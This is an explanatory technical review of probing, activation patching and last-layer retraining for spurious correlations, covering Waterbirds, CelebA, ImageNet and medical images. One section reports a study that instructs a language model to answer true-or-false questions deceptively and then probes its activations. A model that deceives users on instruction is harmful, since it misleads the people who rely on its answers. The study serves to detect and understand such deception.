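In activation patching, a researcher copies part of one input's representation into the network while it processes another input. If the output moves towards the first input's answer, the copied part helps determine the output.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes and compared patching with linear probes in it. The network has one token for each image patch and predicts the count from an additional classification token. Each shape exactly fills one or three patches. The network was 100% accurate on test images.

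One experiment used an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them deleted. The remaining shape looks the same in both images, but copying its token from a middle layer of the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the predicted count from 1 to 2. The reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes recovered the total count only poorly from such tokens, even though swapping one was enough to change the prediction.

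In the last layers, by contrast, probes decoded the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens changed nothing. Probes also reached about 90% accuracy on the classification token in the middle layers, where patching it had no effect. That token determined the prediction only near the end.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. If the head receives only the classification token, the other tokens cannot affect the prediction after tokens exchange information for the last time. Later layers can also overwrite what the classification token holds in the middle of the network with information from the shapes. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation, which they call preliminary. The result is still a useful warning about probing tokens or layers that the head doesn't use.

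The middle-layer result is harder to interpret because patching copies the entire vector, not just the count. The token might carry a partial sum, or a signal that there is another shape elsewhere, which later layers turn into a total. In an image with three shapes, copying the token of the one remaining shape raised the prediction from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that the middle layers hold something less exact than the answer. The dataset had only 100 images for each count, so the probes may also be weak because they had too few training examples. Huang and Chang tested one network on 20 pairs of images.

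Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version of patching that copies only the component along the probe's direction from one input's vector to another's. If the unit vector $u$ is that direction, the second input's vector changes from $h_2$ to $h_2 + (u^\top h_1 - u^\top h_2)\,u$. On Waterbirds, one could use this to exchange the background component between two images without changing the rest of their vectors. The test would depend on the quality of the probe, since patching along a direction that mixes bird and background would change both.

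### Taking a probe apart

A probe's direction can affect the output even when many of the features it weights do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined this in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a September 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

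They broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. This one had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

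Deleting a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activation vector. Deleting 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The model gave valid answers throughout, so the deletions had not simply broken it.

The contrast shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The order is the same, but shared and probe-only features are close enough that the headline difference between them is probably too large.

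Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so this probe had found something that the model uses. The alignment ranking was a poor guide to which features affected the answers because it ignores how active a feature is. Deleting a feature that points in almost the same direction as the probe does nothing if the feature is close to zero on these statements. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both alignment and activity, deleting them changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

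The researchers had good reason not to break down an ordinary logistic-regression probe into features. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every penalty strength they tried, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the weakest and the strongest penalty. Several probes can decode truth equally well from different features, so a probe's weights don't reliably show which features the model uses.

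The deletions did not make the model more honest, either. Its accuracy on 800 statements fell from 40% to 33%. 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" ones. The shared features appear to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement is true. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

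## What retraining the last layer achieves and where it fails

DFR refits only the head, using balanced data, so it can change how much weight each feature gets but not which features the encoder computes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on the four standard benchmarks in 2022.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group (%) | DFR, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) | ERM, mean (%) | DFR, mean (%) |
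|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 41 points on CelebA and by 9 on MultiNLI. DFR came within 1.5 points of Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it trailed by 3. The comparison has no error bars for Group DRO, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

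DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, whereas Group DRO needs them for every training example. On Waterbirds, this means labeling 1,199 images instead of 4,795. But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because it contains 133 waterbirds on land, compared with only 56 in the training set. DFR trains the last layer on these validation images, while Group DRO uses them for tuning.

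Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison for DFR because it also trains on the group-labeled validation data, and it extends those labels to the training set. It scored 1.5 points higher than DFR on CelebA and 1.9 points higher on MultiNLI, but 3.9 points lower on Waterbirds. The two were level on CivilComments.

Training the whole network on a balanced subset of the training data worked less well than DFR, with 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set has only 224 images. With DFR, the encoder can learn from all the data, and only the head is limited to a small balanced sample.

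### The cost to the majority groups

Retraining the last layer raised the mean error rate on Waterbirds from 1.9% to 5.8%. This mean mostly reflects birds on their usual backgrounds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and reported accuracy for each group. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and fell from 99.6% to 95.6% for landbirds on land, which make up 73% of the training set.

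When the results are weighted by each group's share of the training set, mean accuracy drops from 98.1% to 95.3%. On the test set, where half of each kind of bird is on the wrong background, mean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. Whether the new head is better on average therefore depends on where it is used. If the correlation between bird and background will hold in use and no group matters more than another, the old head is the better choice.

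### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. To test its reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which sorts some of those photographs into nine broad classes. A head fitted to 45,000 of the original photographs was 92% accurate on objects on black backgrounds, but 86% accurate on objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

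They then fitted a new head to images with random backgrounds. It did significantly better on such images, and also on objects pasted onto paintings, which were not among the images used for the fit. A head fitted to a mixture of original and random-background images kept nearly all of its accuracy on the original photographs. (Some loss is natural, because the background really does help to classify them.)

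Reliance on texture was harder to correct. Earlier work had found that when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, ImageNet networks tend to classify it by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. Shape bias is the share of such images that a network classifies by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet photographs with ones that don't predict the label.

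| Part trained | Images | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Whole network | stylized | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Whole network | both | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| New head only | stylized | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| New head only | both | 30.6 | 74.5 |

With stylized images alone, the new head closed only a fifth of the gap between 21.4% and 81.4%. Texture was equally useless for the network that scored 81.4%, so the difference must lie mostly in the encoders. An encoder trained on ImageNet apparently represents shape too weakly, or mixes it too much with texture, for a linear head to rely on it.

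When trained on both kinds of images, the new head closed about 70% of the gap to the fully trained network. But this target is easier to reach, because texture still predicts the label in the ordinary photographs and even the fully trained network mostly classifies by texture.

A low shape bias does not by itself prove that the encoder is at fault. One ResNet-50, trained on both ordinary and stylized images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, had a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's. Yet it did much better than the ordinary network when researchers adapted it to outline objects, which suggests that it had learned better shape features but its head gave them little weight. Refitting the ordinary network's head on stylized images raised its shape bias only a little, which is stronger evidence that its encoder is at fault.

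### An ideal head for unseen domains

In domain generalization, a network trains on several kinds of images, or domains, and then has to classify images from a new one. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (*Domain-Adjusted Regression*, 2022) asked whether poor results on the new domain come from the features or from the head. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains and froze the encoder. Then they intentionally broke the rules of the task by fitting a new head to labeled images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested it on separate images.

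This last layer, which was trained with data from the new domain, beat the best methods of the time by 10 to 15 points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the domains, though it fell some five points short on a few of them. Training the last layer the same way on a pretrained encoder that had not been fine-tuned did not reliably give good results, so the large number of features can't explain the success. Fine-tuning on the other domains had evidently built features that were useful in the new one.

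The ideal head is unavailable in practice because fitting it requires labels from the new domain, which the problem assumes we don't have. The experiment shows that a good head exists, but data from the training domains alone may not be enough to find it. The experiment also doesn't show that this head uses the core feature, since a head fitted partly to the test domain can exploit correlations that hold there. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that features can be sufficient without being meaningful.

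Domain-Adjusted Regression is a practical method that fits a head without data from the new domain. It whitens each training domain's vectors separately and requires the head to give every class the same probability at each domain's average vector. The head then ignores shifts in the average across the training domains, and is intended to ignore a similar shift in the new one. On fine-tuned features, the method matched or outperformed earlier methods.

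If someone can label even a small sample from the new domain, refitting the head on it is the obvious thing to try. DFR does something similar on Waterbirds, using labeled validation examples from the groups that the training set lacked.

### How much depends on group balance

Retraining the last layer may not require balanced data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that refitting the head on a held-out part of the training set could substantially improve worst-group accuracy, even though that part has the same spurious correlation as the rest.

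Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works. They first suspected that it counteracts neural collapse, in which the vectors of all training examples in a class shrink towards one point. The majority groups would determine where that point lies. Held-out examples don't collapse, so a new head trained on them would be less skewed towards those groups. But they found no strong sign of collapse on any of the four benchmarks within the usual training time.

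They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for ERM training and for the new head. Refitting improved results significantly only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it made them worse when the balance was worse. A new head fitted at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

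Class and group balance therefore explains the puzzling gains of 2023. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained with a poor class-balancing method, which left the new head a lot of room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the held-out images used for retraining came from the validation set, which has a better balance of groups than the training set.

Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite other work in which the best mixture for that dataset contained more examples from the majority groups. DFR uses equal groups, which may be part of the reason it trails Group DRO on MultiNLI.

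### Balancing without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and several methods try to obtain a balanced sample without them. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own errors. Their method, AFR, trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and refits the head on the other 20%. Each held-out example $i$ gets the weight

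$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples with that label, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly errors count. A penalty on the distance from the old head keeps the new one from sacrificing the majority groups.

With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat{p}_i = 0.05$ gets about 52 times the weight of one of the same class with $\hat{p}_i = 0.95$. Because the network mostly errs on birds with mismatched backgrounds, this setting raises the minority groups' share of the total weight on Waterbirds from about 5% to 46%. The examples have to be held out because the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so its errors on those images would provide little information.

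AFR still uses some group labels, because Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues choose $\gamma$ and the penalty by worst-group accuracy on validation data labeled by group. This practice is common, but Kirichenko and colleagues reasonably object that anyone who has such labels should fit the model to them too. Treating errors as a sign of minority membership is also risky, because an example with a wrong label looks like an error too, and AFR gives it a large weight.

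Hill and colleagues regard AFR as DFR with approximate group balance, and they think DFR is probably the upper limit for methods that refit the head without group labels. Results for SigLIP 2, a recent encoder trained on images and captions, are consistent with this. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2% with a DFR head, 91.3% with an AFR head, and 67.4% with an ordinary head.

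Other methods need even fewer labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* proposes fine-tuning the head on held-out examples where the network and an early-stopped copy of it disagree. This method performed nearly as well as DFR while using no group labels and under 3% of the held-out class labels. NeuronTune (2025) removes entries of the representation that tend to be high when the network makes mistakes, then fits a head to the rest. It uses no group labels, even for tuning.

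Whitening helped DFR on Waterbirds, and in 2026 Holstege and colleagues found that it also improved AFR on that dataset. It made no significant difference to AFR on CelebA or MultiNLI, and it lowered NeuronTune's score on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

#### Spurious features that nobody has identified

Balancing removes only the shortcuts that someone has labeled, so a new head will still use any others in the held-out data, and worst-group accuracy over the known groups won't reveal this. AFR can help if the network's errors happen to expose such a shortcut, but tuning AFR on known groups favours settings that work for those groups.

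There is some evidence that refitting helps anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues in which DFR had the best average performance on benchmarks with unknown spurious attributes. But if Hill and colleagues are right, such gains depend on the held-out data being better balanced in some respect, and nobody can check the balance of a feature they haven't noticed.

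### Missing groups in medical images

DFR needs a balanced set of examples, and CXR-14 doesn't provide one because none of its chest X-rays is known to show a healthy patient with a drain. AFR can still run, and it will give extra weight to sick patients without a drain if the network does badly on them. That should make the head rely less on drains, but reweighting can't add examples of healthy patients with drains.

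Le and colleagues faced the same gap in a collection of skin photographs used to classify lesions as malignant or benign. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. To fill the missing group, the team digitally added patches to malignant images, using 60 to fit the new head and 479 for testing.

| Group | ERM (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
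| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The reported improvement in worst-group accuracy, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is for the group that was worst under ERM. After DFR, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%. The false-alarm rate for these lesions rose from 6% to 22%, which would matter a great deal in a clinic.

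Much of this looks like a shift in the threshold between the classes. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, and the original network missed about 35% of malignant lesions whether or not they had a patch. A head trained on equal numbers of both classes would classify more lesions as malignant even if patches played no role.

The artificial patches may also have created a new shortcut. After DFR, accuracy is higher on images with patches in both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. A head that treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion would be more accurate on benign lesions with patches but less accurate on malignant ones. The head may instead distinguish real patches, which appear only with benign lesions, from added ones, which appear only with malignant lesions. That would make the 98.6% nearly meaningless, but Le and colleagues did not test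 for it.

Their evidence that DFR remains susceptible to the patches comes from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. In some benign images, the refitted model still responded to the patch, though less than to the lesion. They also found that some of the entries that kept large weights respond to the lesion when there is no patch but to the patch when there is one.

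A linear head can't repair an entry that switches from encoding the lesion to encoding the patch when a patch is present. In images with a patch, that entry contains no information about the lesion, so the head can detect the lesion only if other entries encode it. If the entry were instead the sum of the lesion and patch signals, the head could recover the lesion signal by subtracting another entry that encoded the patch alone.

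The maps cover only a few examples from one dataset, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. It is also unclear whether the problem comes from the encoder or from how the head was fitted, because the new head was fitted on only 240 images and 96% of its weights were zero.

### Removing the spurious part of the representation

Another approach is to remove background information from the representation and then fit an ordinary head to what remains. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* on Waterbirds, with frozen encoders that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. They used outlines of the birds to measure how strongly each entry of the representation depends on bird pixels and on background pixels, and kept only the entries that depend most on the bird.

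With ResNet-50, keeping 100 of the 2,048 entries raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, dropping entries only lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because most DINOv2 entries mix core and spurious features. So even knowing exactly where the background is did not make it easy to remove.

The mixing turned out to be partly linear, so a linear map can undo some of it. Darbinyan and colleagues trained one that splits the vector $z$ into a part $z_y$ that predicts the bird, a part $z_c$ that predicts the background, and a remainder. A second linear map reconstructs $z$ from all three. The loss is

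$$L = \text{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + \text{CE}(\hat{c}, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y, z_c),$$

where the first two terms penalize wrong predictions of the bird $y$ and background $c$, the third penalizes poor reconstruction, and HSIC measures statistical dependence between the two parts. For this step they balanced the groups by repeating examples from the smaller ones, so that separating the two parts would not erase information about the bird.

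A head that used only $z_y$ from ResNet-50 reached 78.7%, and keeping just the 20 main directions of variation within $z_y$ raised this to 81.7%. A head fitted directly to data with equally many land and water backgrounds scored 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. So removal worked about as well as fitting a head to balanced data. It didn't save any labels either, because the linear maps need to know the background of every training image. (Darbinyan and colleagues fitted all their heads without regularization, so 82.9% is not the most that these features allow.)

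RoboShot uses no labeled images. It prompts a language model for features likely to be helpful or spurious for a task, turns the descriptions into vectors with the text encoder of a model such as CLIP, and removes the spurious directions from the image vectors. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 58.0% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 54.8% for SigLIP 2. These gains are small compared with DFR's, but DFR uses labeled images.

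*$A^2$* (2026) criticizes reweighting, retraining and vector editing because they act only after the spurious feature has entered the representation. Its method instead changes the encoder's input.

### Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, May 2026) changes the encoder before applying it to the target data. In models trained on images and captions, the vector for an object in a scene is close to the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the scene alone, and the method relies on this regularity. For encoders of the same size, the cosine similarity between the composite image's vector and this sum averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP across 300,000 composite images, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2.

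This makes it possible to remove the background by averaging. They paste one object onto $K$ random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors:

$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same constant for every object, so it can't help tell objects apart. The encoder is then trained to produce an object's $a$ on any background. After the encoder is frozen, an ordinary head is fitted to Waterbirds with ERM. The table gives worst-group accuracy when 95% or 100% of the Waterbirds training images show a bird on its matching background.

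| Encoder and head | CLIP, 95% (%) | CLIP, 100% (%) | SigLIP 2, 95% (%) | SigLIP 2, 100% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, ERM head | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Original encoder, DFR head | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |
| Trained to classify the same composites, ERM head | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Trained to ignore backgrounds, ERM head | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

At 95%, Zaazou and Thomas's method beats DFR by only about a point. At 100%, there are no mismatched images to fit a DFR head on, so they leave DFR out. Their own method's performance barely drops there.

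Its success depends on the composites as well as on perfectly correlated data. The composites combine birds and scenes from the collections behind Waterbirds, and they show birds on all kinds of backgrounds. In effect, Zaazou and Thomas supply the combinations missing from the target data before that data instead of after it. Seeing such images is not enough, however, since an encoder trained to classify them did much worse (third row).

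The method also worked on ordinary photographs. In one test, the target data showed cars only on grass and trucks only on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP encoder, even though the composites had included no trucks. Cutting out the birds with rough boxes instead of exact outlines lowered accuracy on the fully correlated Waterbirds from 91.6% to 82.5%.

Training the encoder on objects pasted onto new backgrounds only works when the spurious feature can be cut away from the object. Gender in CelebA is part of the face, so it can't be separated this way. The training also makes the encoder worse at recognizing backgrounds, so the method is unsuitable for scene classification.
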